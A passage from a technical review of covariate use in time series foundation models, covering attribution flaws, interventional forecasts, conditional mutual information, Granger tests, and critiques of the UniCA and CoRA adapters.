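Time adds a further complication, because a series usually resembles its own recent past. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) criticises "flat" attribution, which gives each variable at each time step a single score without considering the other inputs through which its effect may pass. Suppose the temperature at noon depends partly on the temperature at eleven, and a model forecasts load from the noon reading alone. The eleven o'clock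 reading influences the forecast only through the noon reading, so its own score should be zero. Of four methods based on altering inputs, two gave it zero. Another, ShapTime, gave it 1.27, not far below the 1.60 it gave the same reading in a second model that used both.

The paper's other example is stricter. The noon reading is now always an exact multiple $\delta$ of the eleven o'clock reading, and the models are

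$$f_1 = \beta x_{12}, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_{12} + \gamma\,(x_{12} - \delta x_{11})$$

The term in brackets is zero for every input that can occur, so the two models always make the same forecast. Yet all eight methods tested, four of them gradient-based, gave $x_{11}$ a score above zero in $f_3$, because they altered one reading without the other and measured a response that real data would never trigger.

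These are linear models with two inputs, so they prove that the scores can be wrong but give little evidence of how often this happens in a trained forecaster. Whether the score for $f_3$ is an error also depends on the question. If the eleven o'clock sensor failed, the forecast from $f_3$ would be wrong and the forecast from $f_1$ would not, which matters to an operator worried about faulty sensors. The score misleads only someone who wants to know what the reading adds to the forecast on normal days.

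Under the paper's standard, an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the others are known. In the second example, the eleven o'clock and noon readings determine each other, so the standard, strictly applied, gives both zero. No input then counts as important, even though the forecast plainly depends on temperature. Of the existing methods, the paper favors those that replace a removed value with one that is plausible given the rest of the data. This avoids impossible records but does not settle how to divide credit between duplicates.

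### Changing a covariate to predict an effect

Planners often want more than a ranking of covariates. A shop might forecast next month's sales at the current price and again at a lower one, and take the difference as the effect of the price cut. The shop has altered an input to a fixed model, but its conclusion is about how customers would respond.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, audited this use of foundation models with thresholds fixed before running any of them. The audit used synthetic series with a control $X$, an outcome $Y$ and a common cause $Z$:

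$$X_t = \alpha Z_{t-1} + \rho_x X_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad Y_t = \gamma Z_{t-1} + \beta X_t + \rho_y Y_{t-1} + v_t$$

In the shop, $X$ could be the size of the discount, $Y$ sales and $Z$ the approach of Christmas, which brings both discounts and customers. The true immediate effect of the discount is $\beta$, and $u_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. Bai gave each model one history in which $Z$ influenced $X$ and another in which $X$ varied at random ($\alpha = 0$), as in an experiment. The models then forecast $Y$ with and without a rise in the future values of $X$. A model that had correctly estimated the effect would predict the same change in $Y$ after either history.

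The clearest result comes from the case $\beta = 0$, where changing $X$ does nothing to $Y$. After the histories with a common cause, the models nevertheless predicted an effect:

| Model | Predicted effect of a one-unit rise in $X$ (true effect 0) |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.48 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.44 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with a regression layer for covariates | 0.72 |
| Ordinary regression without $Z$ | 0.42 |

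After the randomised histories, the same models predicted 0.00. Their forecasts had picked up the association between discounts and sales, which is real and useful for prediction but not causal. Scrambling $X$ would harm those forecasts, and $X$ adds predictive value for a forecaster who cannot see $Z$.

Part of this is unavoidable, since no method can correct for a cause missing from its data. So Bai also supplied $Z$, including its future values, which is enough for an ordinary regression to recover the right answer. In the tests with a real effect ($\beta = 1$), Chronos-2's discrepancy between the two kinds of history was still 58 per cent of what it had been with only past values of $Z$. TiRex-2's discrepancy did not shrink, and its response to $X$ after randomised histories fell from 0.97 to 0.63, apparently because the model relied partly on $Z$ instead of $X$. A large response to one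 covariate can thus depend on which others are present.

Some of the discrepancies exceeded the range set in the advance plan, and Bai reports those results as unclassified. Most of the evidence is synthetic, but the audit included two physical systems. In a small wind tunnel where the fan settings varied at random, the models predicted only a fifth to a half of a fan's true effect on air pressure. Altering a covariate in a forecasting model can therefore understate the covariate's effect as well as show an effect that does not exist. Brief extra training on randomised synthetic series cut Chronos-2's discrepancy by 52 to 61 per cent but raised its ordinary forecasting error by 1 to 3 per cent.

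Plans also tend to involve values that have never occurred, such as a price lower than any before. All the models that Ashok and colleagues tested lost accuracy on such values, and simple regressions lost the most. Skill fell further when an event changed more covariates at once.

Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, found the same weakness in 88,476 series about tumour growth, river flow and intensive care. Six foundation models forecast each target given planned treatments or upstream river flows, some of which had not appeared in that series' history. The error was higher with the unfamiliar values in 52 of 54 comparisons, and the models often did little better than chance at predicting whether the target would go up or down. The error increased most when a simulated cancer patient began treatment for the first time, reaching roughly 24 to 57 times its level under familiar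 treatment. That patient's history contains no information about how the tumour responds to treatment, so a model would have to have learned this in earlier training, but the covariate it receives is only a column of numbers that changes from zero.

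## Does a covariate complement the target's history or duplicate it

Han and colleagues take the modest weight on the target in their attention map as a sign that UniCA complements the target's signals rather than duplicating them. It is unclear which weight in the map belongs to the target. More importantly, the size of that weight does not measure how much of a covariate's information the target's history already contains.

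### What a low weight on the target could mean

Neither the map's caption nor the accompanying discussion defines the target's weight. In the paper's equations, the pooling step has no weight for the target, and the later self-attention step has none for individual covariates. The map shows both the target and Covariate 13, so either the code differs from the equations or the map places weights from separate softmaxes side by side, in which case their sizes would not be comparable.

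If the code includes the target in the pool, as the Temporal Fusion Transformer does, a low weight on the target would be unsurprising, because the target's tokens already reach the encoder through the residual connection. The module would avoid duplicating the target in the narrow sense that the pool need not carry those tokens again, but training could produce the same low weight whatever the covariates contained.

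Suppose an engineer forecasts the load on a cable and uses readings from a second meter on the same cable as a covariate. The pool might give the second meter a weight of 0.8 and the target 0.05. The attention map would then fit Han and colleagues' description, with one dominant covariate and little emphasis on the target, even though the covariate almost exactly repeats the target's history. A reader could make the opposite mistake with a model that lacks the residual path, where load history could get most of the weight while a temperature forecast with a small weight still cut the error by a third.

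### Measuring what a covariate adds

Information theory offers an exact measure of added predictive value, called conditional mutual information. Let $F$ be the future value, $Y$ the target's history and $X$ the covariate. The measure is

$$I(F; X \mid Y) = h(F \mid Y) - h(F \mid Y, X)$$

Here $h$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $F$ that remains once the forecaster knows the quantities after the bar. If all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the formula needs only two error variances, those of the best forecasts without and with the covariate:

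$$I(F; X \mid Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2_{F \mid Y}}{\sigma^2_{F \mid Y, X}}$$

Conditional mutual information is measured here in bits, and a covariate that halves the error variance adds half a bit. When it is zero, the covariate cannot improve the best forecast under any measure of error. When it is positive, the covariate improves the forecast distribution but may not improve every error measure. For instance, a warning of a volatile day might correctly widen the forecast range but leave the central forecast, and therefore the squared error, unchanged.

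If the forecaster also has other covariates, they belong in the conditioning set with $Y$. Otherwise, two duplicate covariates would each receive full credit for the same information.

The economist Clive Granger proposed a similar comparison for time series in 1969. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* defines one series as Granger-causing another if its past values improve on a forecast made from the other's past alone. This is a test of prediction, not of cause and effect. A common measure of the strength of Granger causality is $\ln(\sigma_r^2 / \sigma_u^2)$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the error variance of a model that uses only the target's past and $\sigma_u^2$ is that of a model that uses both pasts. For normal variables, this equals exactly twice the conditional mutual information in nats.

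The usual test also looks only at past values, so it undervalues known-future covariates. Tomorrow's holiday flag may be much more useful than yesterday's for predicting tomorrow's load. The same issue arises when Han and colleagues predict electricity prices 48 hours ahead in five power markets, using load and wind forecasts as past-only covariates. The adapter receives the forecasts that accompanied past prices, but not those for the hours it has to predict. The past values probably overlap more with the price history than the coming ones would.

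Partial information decomposition separates the information in two sources into four parts. Some is unique to the target's history ($U_Y$), some is unique to the covariate ($U_X$), some is redundant because either source supplies it ($R$), and some is synergistic because only the two together supply it ($S$). The parts satisfy

$$I(F; Y) = U_Y + R, \qquad I(F; X) = U_X + R, \qquad I(F; X \mid Y) = U_X + S$$

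In these terms, $R$ measures how much a covariate duplicates the history, and $U_X + S$ measures how much the covariate complements it. A single covariate can do both. A simple correlation with the future value reflects $U_X + R$, so it counts duplicated information in the covariate's favour and misses synergy.

The decomposition has three equations for four unknowns, so it needs an extra definition, usually of $R$. Researchers have proposed several definitions that disagree, but this doesn't matter for deciding whether a covariate helps, because $U_X + S$ equals the conditional mutual information under all of them.

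### A better correlation with no added value

A small example shows how far correlation and added value can diverge. Let $y$ be the current load, $x$ a change in the temperature forecast that is independent of the current load, and $F$ the next value of the load:

$$F = 0.8\,y + 0.5\,x + e$$

All three have mean 0 and variance 1, which leaves the random noise $e$ a variance of $1 - 0.64 - 0.25 = 0.11$. The forecaster could also have the second meter's reading, $c$, which equals $y$ plus measurement noise with variance 0.1. The correlation of $c$ with the next value is $0.8/\sqrt{1.1} = 0.76$, and the correlation of $x$ with the next value is 0.50.

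| Covariate | Correlation with $F$ | Error variance using the covariate alone | Error variance using the covariate and $y$ | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.00 | 0.36 | |
| Second meter, $c$ | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0 bits |
| Temperature change, $x$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.86 bits |

A forecaster who chose by correlation would pick the second meter and gain nothing, because it is related to the next value only through $y$, which she already has. On its own, the second meter provides 0.63 bits of information about the next value, but $y$ already provides all of it. The temperature change has a weaker correlation with the next value but cuts the error variance by 69 per cent.

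The temperature change gives 0.21 bits of information about the load on its own, and 0.86 bits once $y$ is known. Knowing $y$ removes the largest source of variation in the load, which makes the effect of temperature easier to detect. The exact split depends on the definition of redundancy. One common definition sets $R$ to the smaller of the two sources' separate contributions, which makes 0.21 bits redundant even though $x$ and $y$ are independent. Another might set $R$ to zero. Under both definitions, $U_X + S$ is 0.86 bits.

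### Hidden value and useful copies

A covariate can be uncorrelated with the target and still be necessary for forecasting it. Suppose a building uses electricity for both heating and cooling. Let $y$ be +1 if the recent load shows that the building is heating and −1 if it is cooling, and let $x$ be +1 on a day colder than usual and −1 on a warmer one. Cold raises the load when the building is heating and lowers it when it is cooling, so the next departure from normal load is $F = yx$. If all four combinations are equally likely, neither $x$ nor $y$ is correlated with $F$. Neither helps alone, but together they determine $F$ exactly, so adding the covariate to the load history provides one bit of information about $F$, all of it synergy.

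Neither a linear regression on $x$ and $y$ nor a Granger test built on linear models would detect anything here, so a test for added value needs a model that can represent such combinations.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CoRA*, introduce another adapter for foundation models and give a different example of hidden value. They point out that a sine wave and a cosine wave have zero correlation, yet a Granger test of the pair is significant. Whether that is so depends on how much history the forecaster uses. With one past value of the sine wave, the cosine completes the forecast:

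$$\sin(\omega t) = \cos\omega \,\sin(\omega(t-1)) + \sin\omega \,\cos(\omega(t-1))$$

But two past values of the sine wave are enough without the cosine:

$$\sin(\omega t) = 2\cos\omega \,\sin(\omega(t-1)) - \sin(\omega(t-2))$$

The cosine adds information when the model has one past value of the target, but it is redundant when the model has two. Real forecasting models also have limited histories. In Han and colleagues' experiments, Chronos-Bolt reads up to 2,048 past values, or 85 days of hourly data. A calendar covariate could supply information about a yearly pattern that a longer history of the target would already contain.

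Errors in the history can also make a copy useful. Suppose the engineer never observes $y$ exactly, only one meter's reading with a noise variance of 0.1, and leaves out the temperature. The error variance is then $1 - 0.64/1.1 = 0.418$. If she adds a second meter with independent noise of the same size and averages the two readings, the noise variance halves and the error variance falls to $1 - 0.64/1.05 = 0.390$. The second meter, which added nothing to a perfect reading, now reduces the error variance by about 7 per cent.

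An experiment by Han and colleagues on filling gaps in a series fits this pattern. They hid between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the target's values and compared MOMENT, a foundation model, with and without a UniCA adapter that had access to the dataset's other variables. The table gives the reduction in squared error with the adapter.

| Dataset | 12.5% hidden | 25% hidden | 37.5% hidden | 50% hidden |
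|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20.6% | 30.4% | 45.2% | 59.9% |
| Weather | 19.5% | 35.0% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| ETTh1, transformer readings | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 38.3% |
| ETTh2, transformer readings | 37.8% | 33.8% | 31.8% | 35.5% |

On three of these four datasets, the adapter helped more when more of the target's history was hidden. ETTh2 was the exception, although Han and colleagues say the gain grew on every dataset. The comparison doesn't include a version of the adapter with its gate closed, so part of the gain may come from training on the dataset rather than from the other variables.

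### The correlations reported for UniCA

Han and colleagues use correlations with the target as evidence that the covariates UniCA learns from images or text are meaningful. For eight datasets, an appendix lists the correlation between the target and each of the first four learned series. For US unemployment, the four values are 0.434, −0.114, 0.459 and −0.371. For air quality, none exceeds 0.055 in absolute value. They conclude that the series are relevant to the forecasting task, and they call this relevance a necessary condition for effective fusion.

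These correlations compare each learned series with the target itself, not with the part of the target's future that its history fails to predict. A learned series that reproduced the target would score 1.0 and add nothing. The strongest correlation listed, 0.459, means that the series shares about 21 per cent of the target's variance, but it does not show whether any of that is information missing from the target's history. Two series with slow trends can also correlate without either one helping to forecast the other.

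The paper's results allow a rough check. The table lists the largest absolute correlation for seven of the eight datasets, alongside each foundation model's average error with and without UniCA.

| Target | Largest correlation | Chronos-Bolt, alone → with UniCA | TimesFM, alone → with UniCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.459 | 0.838 → 0.818 | 0.653 → 0.664 |
| Gasoline price | −0.419 | 0.925 → 0.932 | 0.918 → 0.904 |
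| Solar power | 0.415 | 0.120 → 0.121 | 0.158 → 0.147 |
| Traffic volume | 0.289 | 0.567 → 0.502 | 0.438 → 0.438 |
| Precipitation index | −0.117 | 0.505 → 0.515 | 0.529 → 0.533 |
| Influenza | −0.114 | 0.616 → 0.624 | 0.692 → 0.692 |
| Air quality | −0.055 | 0.626 → 0.612 | 0.643 → 0.642 |

The correlations don't predict the gains well. On unemployment, which has the strongest correlation, the adapter lowered one model's error by about 2 per cent and raised the other's by about 2 per cent. On air quality, which has almost no correlation, Chronos-Bolt improved by about 2 per cent. The largest gain was in percentage error on traffic volume, which fell from 0.596 to 0.307, but the mean absolute error there rose from 0.539 to 0.595.

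Most of these differences are small, and Han and colleagues warn that the short text datasets may have too few observations to support consistent conclusions. They also compared four language models for encoding the text. With Chronos-Bolt, the mean absolute error was 0.628 on the precipitation index and 0.738 on air quality, whichever language model was used. Since four quite different encodings gave the same error to three decimal places, the text probably has little influence on the forecast.

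### Testing for added value

The most direct test is to remove the covariate and retrain the model. If $Z$ stands for the other covariates and $E$ for the error on held-out data, which neither version has seen, the estimate of added value is

$$\Delta_X = E(Y, Z) - E(Y, Z, X)$$

The models with and without the covariate need the same length of history and the same amount of tuning. If the target-only model had a short history, almost any covariate would look like a complement. The comparison must also use held-out data, because adding an input to an ordinary regression cannot raise its error on the training data, even if the input is random.

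The covariate must also contain no information from after the start of the forecast that a forecaster could not have known. Near-copies of the target are a particular risk. When Xu and colleagues forecast creatinine in intensive care, they masked the 24-hour creatinine input to stop the answer from leaking into the model. If they had left it in, it would have appeared to improve the forecast enormously.

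A test that takes less compute is to check whether the covariate predicts the errors of a target-only forecast. It suits frozen foundation models, which already produce such a forecast without training. In the worked example, the target-only forecast is $0.8y$ and its error is $0.5x + e$. The second meter is uncorrelated with this error, while the temperature change has a correlation of $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ with it, so this test ranks the two covariates correctly.

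This shortcut can undervalue a covariate that mixes old and new information. Suppose the available covariate is $w = y + x$. Regressing the errors on $w$ lowers the error variance only from 0.36 to 0.235, but a forecaster with both $y$ and $w$ can recover $x$ by subtraction and reach 0.11. To avoid this, one can also predict the covariate from the target's history and regress the forecast errors on what remains. Here the remainder is $w - y = x$, which gives 0.11.

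Reversing the order would defeat the purpose. One of the rival adapters in Han and colleagues' comparison regresses the target on the covariates first and passes the residual to the foundation model. In the example, this procedure would attribute 58 per cent of the variance in the next value to the second meter before accounting for the history. The adapter also raised Chronos-Bolt's average error across 12 datasets from 0.472 to 0.494.

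Because many gains are only 1 or 2 per cent, each version of the model should be trained from several random starts. The roughly 6,000 test forecasts for UniCA's load dataset overlap, and they cover only about 126 separate 48-hour periods. A confidence interval that treats all 6,000 errors as independent would be far too narrow, so researchers should resample whole blocks of days. A third version, trained with a scrambled copy of the covariate, would show how much of the gain comes from the covariate's information rather than from having one more input.

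Han and colleagues could also test the claim that Covariate 13 complements the target by adding the target's history to UniCA's pool as if it were a covariate. This copy would add no information, because the residual connection already supplies the same history to the encoder. If the copy still received a large weight, a large weight on Covariate 13 could not be evidence that Covariate 13 complements the target. A small weight on the copy would be weak support for the claim, but one trial with an exact copy would not show how the module treats partial duplicates.

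### CoRA's Granger-style weights

CoRA is an attempt to build added predictive value into the weights themselves. Qin and colleagues pass each covariate through a frozen foundation model suited to its type, which turns it into a single vector. A linear layer brings the vectors to a common length, and the adapter averages them:

$$H = \text{softmax}(W_{GC})\,\hat{E}$$

$\hat{E}$ holds one row per covariate, and $W_{GC}$ holds one learned number per covariate. Qin and colleagues call $W_{GC}$ the Granger Causality Embedding. A small network then converts $H$ into three adjustments, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$, that shift and rescale the last stage of the target's own forecast:

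$$\hat{F} = (1 + \alpha)\,\text{Head}\big(\gamma + (1 + \beta)\,E_{\text{target}}\big)$$

All three adjustments start at zero, so training begins from the foundation model's target-only forecast and departs from it only where doing so lowers the error. This is a sensible design for finding complementary information, but the equations don't compute Granger causality. The adapter learns the weights by reducing forecast error, as UniCA does, and never compares a model that has a given covariate with one that lacks it.

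Qin and colleagues compare the learned weights with Granger scores on ETTh1, where the target is a transformer's oil temperature and the covariates are six power-load measurements. They compute the scores on 1,000 stretches of data. For each stretch, they fit one model to the target's past and another to the target's past and one covariate's past, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' error variances. They report a strong correlation between the scores and the weights.

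The 1,000 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each correlation uses six points, and six unrelated pairs of normal values give a correlation beyond ±0.81 about 5 per cent of the time. By the equation for $H$, the weights do not depend on the input, so every comparison uses the same six weights. The stretches also come from one dataset, so they are far from independent. Each Granger score is calculated for one covariate without the other five, so near-duplicates could all score well.

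The ablations bear more directly on added value. Qin and colleagues forecast electricity prices in five markets with two covariates each, mostly forecasts of load and of generation. They compared the full adapter with a version fine-tuned without covariates and with one that replaced the learned weights by equal ones. The squared errors were:

| Market | CoRA | No covariates | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
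| Nord Pool | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| PJM (United States) | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Belgium | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.356 |
| France | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Germany | 0.401 | 0.458 | 0.472 |
| Average | 0.278 | 0.296 | 0.301 |

The paper reports 0.273 for Nord Pool with equal weights, but its average of 0.301 is correct only if that figure is 0.237, so the last two digits are probably swapped.

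The covariates lowered the average error by 6 per cent, with reductions of 12 per cent in Germany and less than 1 per cent in France. This is evidence that they complement the price history, at least outside France. The comparison isn't a strict test, because fine-tuning without covariates trains different parameters from the adapter's, and the table doesn't report variation across training runs. The comparison also removes both covariates together, so it doesn't show whether the one with the larger weight added more.

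With equal weights, the covariates made forecasts slightly worse on average. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned weights reflect each covariate's causal importance. Another explanation follows from their equations. Every numerical covariate passes through the same linear layer, so with equal weights the adapter receives only the average of the load and wind vectors. Swapping the two would not change the forecast, even though high load tends to raise prices and strong wind tends to lower them. Unequal weights allow the adapter to tell the covariates apart, regardless of which matters more. To separate the two explanations, Qin and colleagues could keep equal weights but give each covariate its own linear layer.

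Qin and colleagues also tested UniCA and CoRA on the text datasets, building both on a foundation model called Sundial. Sundial's average error was 0.662 alone and 0.661 with UniCA. On unemployment, where Han and colleagues found their highest correlations, the error was 0.778 with and without UniCA. CoRA reduced the average error to 0.641, about 3 per cent better than Sundial alone, so the text may contain information that the targets' histories lack and that UniCA did not extract. Training alone could also explain the gain, and Qin and colleagues did not test this on the text datasets because they ran their no-covariate ablation only on electricity prices. Repeating the ablation on the text datasets would show how much of the 3 per cent came from the text.
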